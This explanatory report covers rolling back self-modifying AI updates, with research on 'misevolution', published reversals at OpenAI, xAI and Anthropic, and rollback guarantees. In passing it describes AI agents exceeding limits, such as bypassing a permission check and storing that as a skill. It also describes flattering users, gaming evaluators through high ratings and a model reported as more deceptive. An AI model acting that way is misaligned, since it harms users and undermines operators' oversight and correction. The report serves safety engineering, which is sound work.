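# Rolling Back Self-Modifying AI Updates That Weaken Safety Performance

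## Why an approved self-modifying update may have to be undone

A rollback returns a live software system to an earlier version and deals with whatever the withdrawn version left behind. Software companies routinely roll back faulty releases. Rollbacks have become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some AI systems now take part in their own development by rewriting their instructions, storing lessons from past work, building tools or supplying material for their own retraining. A self-modifying update is a lasting change that the system itself proposed or produced. Such an update can pass review, go live and make the system better at its job but worse at refusing harmful requests or staying within its permissions. The operator then has to consider undoing it.

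### The changeable parts of a system

Most current AI products are built on a language model, a program that generates text using billions of numbers, called weights, that developers set through training. Several other parts surround the model. The prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives with each request. Memory keeps notes from one session to the next. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. The workflow sets the order of the steps and may divide the work among several models. Permissions limit which data the system can read and which actions it can take. An agent combines these parts to carry out a task in several steps with little supervision.

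Lonkar (2026) describes an agent by much the same list in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, and allows for some parts to be closed to change. Permissions are the obvious part to close, since an agent that can widen its own permissions can get around most other limits. Memory is usually the part most open to change. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a component that reads the record of a failed task, works out the cause (a wrong date format, say) and writes a short lesson into long-term memory. When a similar task comes up, a similarity search retrieves the lesson and places it at the front of the model's input, which changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

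The parts also differ in how well people can inspect and reverse them. Anyone can compare two versions of a prompt line by line and put the old one back. A reviewer can read a memory too, but *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that the reviewer won't know how strongly its contents will shape later decisions. A change to the weights shows up only in behaviour.

A hypothetical customer-support agent handles 100,000 requests a day. It answers questions, changes orders and issues refunds up to a limit. It also reviews its own conversations and proposes improvements. One proposal rewrites the refund passage of its prompt and adds a set of lessons to its memory. Reviewers approve the update, and the agent then resolves more requests without human help. But its rate of policy violations, the share of requests in which it breaks at least one written rule, rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The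 agent still follows every written rule in 99.8% of requests, but violations rise from 100 to 200 a day, which adds 3,000 in a 30-day month.

### How far companies have gone

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems, added 20 case studies, and found that 70% of production agents rely on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of tuning weights. The figure doesn't directly measure self-modification, but it shows which parts of an agent most operators can change.

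Accounts from 2026 are consistent with this. LinkedIn runs a support agent whose prompts evolve, usually in a weekly cycle. A program generates candidate prompts, scores them, recombines the best and repeats. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that they avoid retraining because support knowledge changes too quickly, and that longer-lived knowledge enters the system only as versioned, tested files. The software company Uniphore goes further in one respect, according to Wang and Qi (2026) in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*. It lets edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills (stored procedures for a task) go live without human sign-off, though weight updates still require it.

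Model weights do change in some live products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on interactions with real users and says it produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, an online course publisher, dates Cursor's account to March 2026 and adds that the checkpoints go directly into production. This is only partly self-modification, because the model supplies the behaviour it learns from but the company runs the training. At that pace, a version can be replaced before a slow test of it has finished.

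### From proposal to permanent adoption

Lonkar divides the life of an update into four stages: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. The scheme is theoretical and has been tried only in simulation, but its stages match what careful operators do.

The system, or a program attached to it, first generates a candidate update from past experience. The operator freezes the candidate so that nobody, including the system, can alter it. Reviewers then test it on cases that were not used to make it. To pass, the candidate must improve at least one chosen objective by a worthwhile amount. No protected measure may worsen by more than the tolerated decline, a limit the operator sets before anyone sees the results. The candidate must also pass mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions and data access, and better task performance cannot make up for failing one.

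An approved update next enters a canary, a limited activation on a small share of traffic or with reduced permissions. For the support agent, 1% of traffic would mean 1,000 requests a day. Activation is when the update begins to affect real users or real actions, so the canary is already a small activation. Lonkar would bar the candidate from changing itself during this stage, because otherwise the version under observation would no longer be the version that passed. If the canary goes well, the operator extends the update to everyone and commits it as the new permanent version; otherwise, the operator restores the old one. The support agent's problem was discovered only after the update had reached all 100,000 daily requests.

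### Governance performance

Governance performance is how well a system does on safety and oversight tasks, as distinct from the work users want from it. For the support agent, an operator could measure the share of harmful requests it refuses, such as a request for another customer's address. A program could calculate the share of the agent's refunds that stay within the permitted limit. The operator could also compare the agent's reports with the payment records to check whether the money went out when a ticket reads "refund issued".

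Task performance can rise while these measures fall because the process that selects updates usually rewards the task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that completes a repair by bypassing a permission check. An evaluator (the person, program or model that scores behaviour) that checks only whether the repair is complete gives it a high mark. The agent stores the workaround as a skill and uses it again, and a model trained on the resulting work may pick up the same shortcut. The support agent could learn a similar shortcut, because an over-generous refund ends a conversation quickly and pleases the customer, and both count as success.

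This is only a tendency. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) caution in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that utility and safety need not be opposed, though they also stress that usefulness in one setting does not authorise wider reuse. LinkedIn's system treats business rules as hard constraints and discards any candidate prompt that violates them. In a two-week trial covering some 88,000 product-question conversations, the share resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and Wang and colleagues report no worsening in moderation incidents. However, they publish no rates for those incidents, and two weeks is a short time to look for rare ones.

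### The misevolution experiments

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary self-improvement can weaken safety. The researchers use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that strays from its intended course and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. They examined changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow, in most cases by measuring an agent's safety before and after running an existing self-improvement method.

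To study memory, the researchers ran a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds on a standard collection of real software faults. The agent distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, once without the strategies and once with them. To study workflow, they used a method that searches for better arrangements of steps and ran it for 20 rounds on programming exercises. The workflow began as a single step that writes an answer and ended as three independent attempts followed by a step that picks among them.

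| Part changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Nothing in the final workflow looked dangerous. Shao and colleagues traced the fall in safety performance to the step that chose among three answers. It favored the most detailed answer, which tends to be the most harmful when the request is for malicious code.

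The decline also varied in speed. A model that trained itself on coding tasks of its own invention lost safety gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service setting, the safety of an agent with growing memory stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Each measurement of this agent's safety used only ten test queries, so the exact timing means little. Still, an operator who checks the support agent once a month could catch a gradual decline early but miss a sudden one for weeks.

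These are laboratory results on a few models, and the effect sizes will not carry over to a given product. The workflow agent complied with most harmful requests from the outset. The memory comparison sets an agent with no stored strategies against one with them, so part of the fall may come from the extra text in the input rather than the lessons in it. The tool experiments have no earlier baseline. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, which is alarming but does not show that safety declined. The study does establish that a method that optimises only task performance can lower refusal rates substantially.

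### Why approval does not settle the matter

Reviewers test only a sample, so they can miss an increase in violations. If the support agent's reviewers replayed 1,000 past requests, they would expect one violation at the old rate and two at the new rate. A version with the doubled rate would still produce one violation or none in about 41% of such tests. A day of the 1% canary could miss the increase for the same reason. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes much more traffic, which the operator may get only after full activation.

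The scoring can fail as well. On Uniphore's platform, a language model judged whether a set of training data was varied enough to use, with instructions to mark down sets in which a few sources dominated. Wang and Qi found that in the deployed setting it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the data, and reported no error. In Lonkar's simulation, half the candidates on average were harmful, and the evaluator overstated the benefit of every candidate by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An approval gate that used these scores uncorrected let through at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. With a smaller overstatement of 0.10, it let no harmful candidates through. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the error, which an operator who never checks the evaluator will not know.

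Even a sound test covers only the requirements someone wrote into it, under the conditions at the time. Wang and colleagues list changes that affect LinkedIn's agent: product launches, withdrawn help articles, refreshed search indices, and new versions of the underlying model. A holiday season could bring the support agent far more refund disputes than its test set contained. Edits also affect more than their target. Wang and Qi deployed three approved prompt edits on 50 airline-service tasks and found that they changed the outcome of 17% of the tasks beyond normal run-to-run variation, some for the better and some for the worse.

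Then there is accumulation. Suppose that the operator compares each update with the version just before it and tolerates a rise of 0.02 percentage points in violations. Five updates in a row can each pass and together take the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Lonkar's answer is a reference version, a fixed and approved version against which every later one has to be measured. If the operator replaces the reference from time to time, each replacement needs its own test and its own tolerance, and the total decline *D* from the original then has a known ceiling:

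*D* ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

Here ε is the tolerance for the current version against the current reference, and each ρ is the tolerance allowed at one replacement. With three replacements and every tolerance set to 0.02 points, the violation rate can rise by at most 0.08 points. The bound is statistical and holds only while the measure and the mix of requests stay the same, a condition that live use tends to break.

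### Rollback and its alternatives

If an operator discovers that the support agent's violation rate has doubled, one option is to roll back the update. This means restoring the earlier prompt and memory and dealing with the update's other effects, including refunds already paid in error. Restoring only the prompt would be incomplete, because lessons stored in memory under the new instructions could still influence the agent.

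A fix-forward leaves the update in place and corrects it with another, such as a new sentence in the prompt about refund limits. This keeps the gains in task performance, but the correction is itself untested. The repairs in the misevolution study were fix-forwards. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. Additional safety training for one self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original rate. More thorough repairs might do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a quick correction restores the safety lost in an update.

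Pausing stops the agent from serving requests, or from taking certain actions, and sends the work to human staff. This prevents further violations while people investigate, but it doesn't change the version, so the fault remains if the operator resumes without doing anything else. Withdrawing the product ends the service altogether, which makes sense when no earlier version was acceptable either. The support agent's operator can instead return to an earlier version with a known rate of 0.1%, provided that someone kept a complete copy of it.

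## Published reversals at AI companies

At least three AI companies have published accounts, with dates, of changes to live products that they had to reverse. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. In July 2025, xAI switched off Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, after it began writing antisemitic replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two series of faults, one in summer 2025 and one in spring 2026.

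People made all of these changes. The companies don't say whether an AI model drafted any of the code, but they present every change as their own work, so none of the four cases is a rollback of a self-modifying update. The cases are still relevant because the operator of a self-modifying system would also have to notice the problem, decide what to do and restore the earlier version. The OpenAI and xAI cases concern safety. Anthropic describes both of its cases as losses of quality and mentions no effect on safety.

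The companies wrote these accounts of their own mistakes after users had noticed something was wrong. Faults that nobody outside the companies noticed are probably missing from the accounts.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns.

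The update changed the model's weights. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The new version combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. High ratings similarly misled the customer-service agent in the misevolution study.

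Before launch, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those about behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm, so a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users could pass them. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but its launch process did not test for sycophancy.

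The first warning came before the launch, when some of the experts who talk to each new model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. With good scores and satisfied users, OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout watching early usage and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, a fix-forward meant to reduce the harm quickly until it could restore the previous version. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the sycophancy this removed. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The previous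 version was back for everyone on about Tuesday 29 April, four days after the rollout had finished.

The rollback itself took only about one of those four days, and the company had a previous version ready to restore. Most of the delay occurred because the company had not measured what had got worse.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers could try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one. OpenAI had used its existing tests for hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) and deception mostly to track progress over time. The most important change is that problems of this kind can now block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. For the hypothetical support agent, the equivalent would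 be letting a reviewer hold back an update because its refund conversations read oddly, before anyone has measured a violation rate.

### xAI's Grok, July 2025

xAI changed Grok's instructions by accident at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025. An update to code that runs before a post reaches the chatbot added a set of old, discarded instructions to its prompt, according to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The old instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. When the post was hateful, these instructions led Grok to match it. Grok praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic replies, in some cases without any prompting. The Senate task force's *Task Force Letter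 to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says Grok repeated a single neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

xAI's full statement, copied on the website *groks instructies*, describes the company's usual testing. Staff first evaluate a new language model alone, then connect it to the Grok service and test the two together, including trying the system prompt against the range of people who post on X. xAI doesn't say whether anyone ran these tests on the July update, or with what result. Tests of the language model alone could not have found the fault, because the model had not changed. A test of the whole service might have found it, if the test ran the new code and used hostile posts.

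xAI staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. They switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, roughly 16 hours after the update. Even if the first sighting came at the very end of the morning, Grok continued to answer posts for another three hours. xAI gives increased abusive use as its reason for the decision.

This was a pause, not yet a rollback. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company announced through Grok's account the same day that it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt and observing how the replies changed. They deleted the old instructions, restructured the surrounding system, and replayed the kinds of posts and threads that had triggered the problem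 to confirm that Grok no longer responded in the same way. Grok was active again by the time Engadget reported on the statement, which xAI had posted late on Friday 11 July. xAI does not say when Grok returned, so the 16 hours cover only the time the faulty version was live.

xAI also published the new system prompt and said that it had added monitoring and pre-release checks, without specifying them. It had made similar promises before. After an earlier incident in May 2025, as CNBC Africa reported, the company undertook to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review and to set up a team to monitor its replies around the clock. The July fault reached the prompt through a code update, so a rule about reviewing prompt edits may not have covered it. It also went live late at night and staff reported seeing it in the morning, which is the sort of gap that round-the-clock monitoring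 should close. xAI doesn't say whether the team was working by then.

A self-modifying system could easily produce the same kind of fault. Even if the support agent is allowed to edit its tools but not its prompt file, a tool that inserts text into the model's input can still change the agent's instructions.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude. They were harder to see than sycophancy or hate speech, which are easy to recognise once they appear.

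The routing fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers being prepared for a version that could take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers misrouted many more, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

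The corruption fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

Claude chooses each token by calculating a probability for every candidate and drawing from the most likely ones. The sampling fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which in some configurations returned completely wrong results. A correction that seemed well founded had made things worse,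 which is relevant to the choice between a rollback and a fix-forward.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Its engineers also try out the new version by hand and release it to a small canary group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a benchmark task correctly after a bad token or a misrouted request.

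The first warning came from users, who began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its explanation for the delay has several parts:

- Each fault had different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause.
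- Routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some people had a consistently bad experience while others saw nothing unusual.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported as feedback, which made the problems difficult to reproduce.
- Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the routine server change made that day.

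The sampling fault could also appear or disappear depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might fail once and then work.

Anthropic rolled back the change that caused the corruption fault on 2 September, after eight days. It rolled back the sampling change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after Opus 3 users had reported problems consistent with the same cause. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. They then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic corrected the code behind the routing fault and deployed the fix on 4 September. The rollout on its own platform was complete by 16 September, 42 days after the fault began, and Anthropic gives 18 September as the date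 for Amazon's cloud service.

Opus 3 users continued to have the problem for eight days after the first rollback. An operator who reverses a change on the model where the fault was found still has to find out which other models received it.

Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and planned better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

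### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code had a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes it to three separate changes, each of which made the product worse for a different group of users at a different time. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the complaints were again hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

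In the earliest change, Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default setting for how much the model reasons before acting from high to medium, because at high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first kept the new default and made the setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a selector in the interface, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, the company reversed the change. The tests had measured the trade-off more or less correctly in this case, but Anthropic had misjudged which side of it users would prefer.

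On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change to save computation when someone returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the original change.

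Anthropic calls this a quality problem, which is reasonable for a coding assistant. In an agent that handles money, the same bug could affect safety. If the support agent lost its reasoning at every turn, it might no longer have its reasons for declining a refund two messages earlier, and might approve the refund when the customer asked again.

The bug also made sessions take more computing power to run, and Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers used up their allowances faster than expected. Reverting the code could not restore that usage. On 23 April the company reset the limits for all subscribers.

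The third change was a line added to the system prompt. Opus 4.7, a new model, tended to write at length, so the line instructed it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on 16 April. During the wider investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

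Anthropic doesn't say what that evaluation measured or how many tasks it contained, and a 3% drop on one test out of many could be partly chance. Removing the line was still sensible, since it was easy to do and users were already complaining. The company also says that the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its GPT-4o update, whose changes had each looked beneficial individually. Testing each proposed change separately is therefore not enough, which matters even more for systems that make many small changes to themselves.

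Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. If a change could reduce the model's intelligence, the company adds an observation period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will use the exact version released to the public. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty March code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not, so the company is giving its reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

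### How long the reversals took

The accounts strongly suggest that noticing and understanding a problem usually takes longer than reversing it. OpenAI took three days to start rolling back GPT-4o, and the rollback itself took a day. Anthropic removed the word limit from Claude Code's prompt immediately after the broader test. The routing fault is an exception because the fix took another twelve days to reach all of Anthropic's own platform. The reasoning setting is a different kind of exception because users complained early and most of the delay came from deciding what to do.

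Both safety cases ended within days, but that doesn't show that companies reverse safety problems faster in general. Grok's replies were public and shocking, and ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to anyone who used it. The support agent's fault would be much harder to notice, because it would add only one violation per 1,000 requests and a customer who gets too large a refund has no reason to complain. The Claude faults were also hard to notice, but the support agent's operator could not count on users to report the problem. At 100 additional violations a day, a four-day delay would lead to 400 violations and a 42-day delay to 4,200.

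Self-modification also makes a slow reversal harder, because the system may keep changing in the meantime. Cursor reports a new checkpoint of its coding model every five hours. At that pace, there would be about 19 newer versions after four days, and the operator would have to work out which of them had the fault.

Companies can avoid the problem by finding the decline before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October 2026, after internal tests. In those tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorised tasks, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

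The times below run from the moment a change went live. For GPT-4o they run from the end of the rollout.

| Change | Concern | Went live | Reversed | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Safety | 25 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 4 days |
| Grok's old instructions | Safety | 7 July 2025, 11 PM | Switched off 8 July, 3:13 PM; date of return not given | 16 hours |
| Claude: routing fault | Quality | 5 August 2025 | 16 September on Anthropic's own platform | 42 days |
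| Claude: corruption fault | Quality | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: sampling fault | Quality | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–10 days; 17–18 days |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning setting | Quality | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Quality | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: word limit | Quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

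## What a rollback must guarantee and what to prepare before activation

OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and restored it in about a day. The operator of a system that changes itself every week needs to know, before activating each update, that they can do the same. That means deciding what a rollback has to achieve, and then preparing for it while the old version is still running.

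### Six guarantees

A rollback must guarantee six things, and each needs a condition that an inspector from outside the team could test. The figures here are examples for the support agent.

1. The operator finds a decline within a stated exposure, meaning the number of requests the update handles before anyone notices. The limit could be 50,000 requests for a doubling of the violation rate, by which point the update would have caused about 50 additional violations. An inspector can plant violations at the higher rate in a copy of the traffic and count the requests until the alarm.
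2. The operator can restore a complete earlier version within a stated time, such as 30 minutes. An inspector can order a restoration without warning, time it and compare every restored part with the stored original.
3. The power to restore lies outside the updated system. An inspector can use the agent's own credentials to try to delay the restoration or delete the stored copy, and every attempt should fail.
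4. The operator checks behaviour as well as configuration. The restored version repeats a fixed set of tests and has to score within a stated distance of its earlier results.
5. The operator lists and handles the update's outside effects. An inspector can draw 50 refunds from the payment provider's records and look for each one in the operator's list, along with a decision to leave it, reverse it or offset it.
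6. The record survives. An inspector can compare the audit log after the restoration with a copy stored elsewhere. An operator who restores yesterday's backup of the whole database would fail, because today's log entries would disappear along with today's memory.

Operators can most easily guarantee in full the control of the restoration and the survival of the record, because both depend mainly on who has access to what. They can completely restore only the parts they hold. Many agents run on a model that another company hosts, and if that company withdraws or changes the model, restoring the old prompt and memory will not bring back the old behaviour.

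Detection is probabilistic. The operator might promise to find a doubled violation rate 95% of the time, but cannot promise to find a decline in something nobody measures. Lonkar accepts the same limit for the whole audit. The behaviour check also covers only a sample. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the source of a harmful change may leave its effects in whatever the system has since built from it. For example, deleting a coding agent's stored shortcut might not remove it from a model already trained on the agent's work.

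Outside effects are the clearest case of a partial guarantee. The operator can promise to list and deal with every effect, but not to undo it. For example, the company may be able to reclaim a refund, but it cannot reverse the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

### Preparing the update and the way back

The operator first freezes the update and computes its fingerprint, a short string derived from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the string, so anyone can later confirm that the live version is the one that passed review. Lonkar would record the fingerprints of both the candidate and the version it replaces. The Grok failure suggests also fingerprinting the complete text that reaches the model for a few standard requests, since a code update can change that text without changing the prompt file.

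Next comes the recovery package, which holds everything needed to restore the earlier version. Lonkar's list includes the earlier configuration, tool versions, routing and any steps for converting data back to an older format. For the support agent, a full package would look like this:

| Part | What the operator keeps | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy, or the host company's exact version name | The old prompt runs on a different model |
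| Prompt | The full text before the refund passage changed | Staff rebuild the old wording from memory |
| Memory | A snapshot taken just before activation | The new lessons keep influencing refunds |
| Tools | The versions of the refund and order tools | The old prompt calls a function that no longer exists |
| Permissions | The earlier refund limit and data access | The old version runs with wider powers |
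| Routing | The rules and switches that send requests to each version | Some customers stay on the update |
| Migration steps | Instructions for converting data back | The old version cannot read newer customer notes |

Memory is difficult to roll back because restoring a snapshot removes the bad lessons along with everything useful the agent has stored since, such as a customer's request to be contacted only by email. If each entry is labeled with the version that wrote it, the operator can remove some entries and keep others.

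The operator then lists the actions that nobody can reverse. Lonkar would identify these before enabling the update and control them more strictly. Besides limiting the share of traffic, a canary can exclude certain customers, switch off certain tools, cap the number of tool calls or close some data to the new version. For an agent that can modify records, Lonkar suggests that shadow mode or human approval may suit better than live execution. In shadow mode, the new version works on copies of real requests and none of its decisions take effect. This is safe, but it tests a support agent incompletely because the customer replies to the live version's answer, not the shadow's. Human approval of each refund would allow the conversation with the new version to continue.

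Next, the operator sets the tolerated declines before seeing the audit results, because an operator who set them afterward could easily settle on a limit that the update happens to meet. Lonkar's rule requires the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that allows for sampling error, to stay within the limit, not just the sample average. A small test can therefore end without a verdict. The operator then keeps the current version, as after a rejection, but logs the two outcomes separately.

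Averages can hide rare but serious events, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for them. The support agent's operator might tolerate a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the overall violation rate, but not a single disclosure of one customer's address to another.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the canary. The stop conditions should be in writing, and the program that enforces them has to be independent of the update. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o early on, so the manager on duty for the support agent could be allowed to stop a canary on suspicion alone and explain afterwards. Lonkar also suggests sorting updates into risk tiers before testing, with changes to financial workflows in the highest tier. The agent's new refund passage would then need a narrower canary and more senior approval than a change to its greeting.

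The last step is to rehearse the rollback. Lonkar wants a tested recovery procedure, not an informal instruction to put the old prompt back. The operator should run the new version on a copy of the system long enough for it to write some memories and issue some test refunds, then restore the old version. Restoring a clean copy would not test the data conversion or the handling of refunds. The rehearsal also shows how long restoration takes, which the operator can compare with the promised 30 minutes.

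### Why the update must stay fixed during its canary

The four stages in Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, differ in the consequences of a failure. If a candidate fails its audit, the operator rejects it and has nothing to undo, since no customer has used it. An update that has passed its audit may enter a canary but does not yet affect anyone. A failure during the canary is the first that requires a rollback, including actions to compensate for external effects. After commitment, the update handles all traffic, and the system may start building later updates on it.

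In the audit, a candidate must show improvement over the version now in use, since otherwise there is no reason to adopt it. On protected measures, the candidate is compared with the fixed reference version instead. Each audit must also use fresh test cases, including when the system receives its audit results and revises the candidate.

An update that changed itself during the canary would no longer be the version that passed the audit, and the canary's results would be hard to interpret. Suppose the support agent runs a canary of 1,000 requests a day for 20 days and writes itself a new refund lesson halfway through. If violations run at 0.1% before the lesson and 0.3% after it, the canary's overall rate will be 0.2%, which is not the rate of either version. The change could also affect the measurement. Lonkar points out that a candidate can alter the mechanism that later produces the evidence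 about it, for example by changing the output format that the evaluator reads.

If the system has to adapt during the canary, Lonkar would treat each resulting version as a new candidate or require a separately justified method for continuous learning. For an agent with memory, the operator must decide which entries count as updates. For example, a lesson that late parcels deserve a full refund is an update, but a note that one customer's parcel arrived late is ordinary data.

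### Provisional rules in the Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a simpler gate than Lonkar's and ran it with real language models. In their system, the agent can write new rules for itself in plain language, but a separate program controls which rules are kept. The agent cannot edit that program, the evaluator, or the stored test cases.

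The program scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after every turn. When scores stall or drop, it posts a notice, and the agent examines the failure and writes a rule to prevent it. The rule takes effect immediately but provisionally, while the program tests it by replaying up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had gone well. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

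Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks involving everyday apps, command-line work, and airline and retail customer service. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those (55%), the rule fixed the failure that had prompted it but damaged something that had worked before. An operator who checked only for that fix would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful rules may be higher, because two protected sessions are a very small sample.

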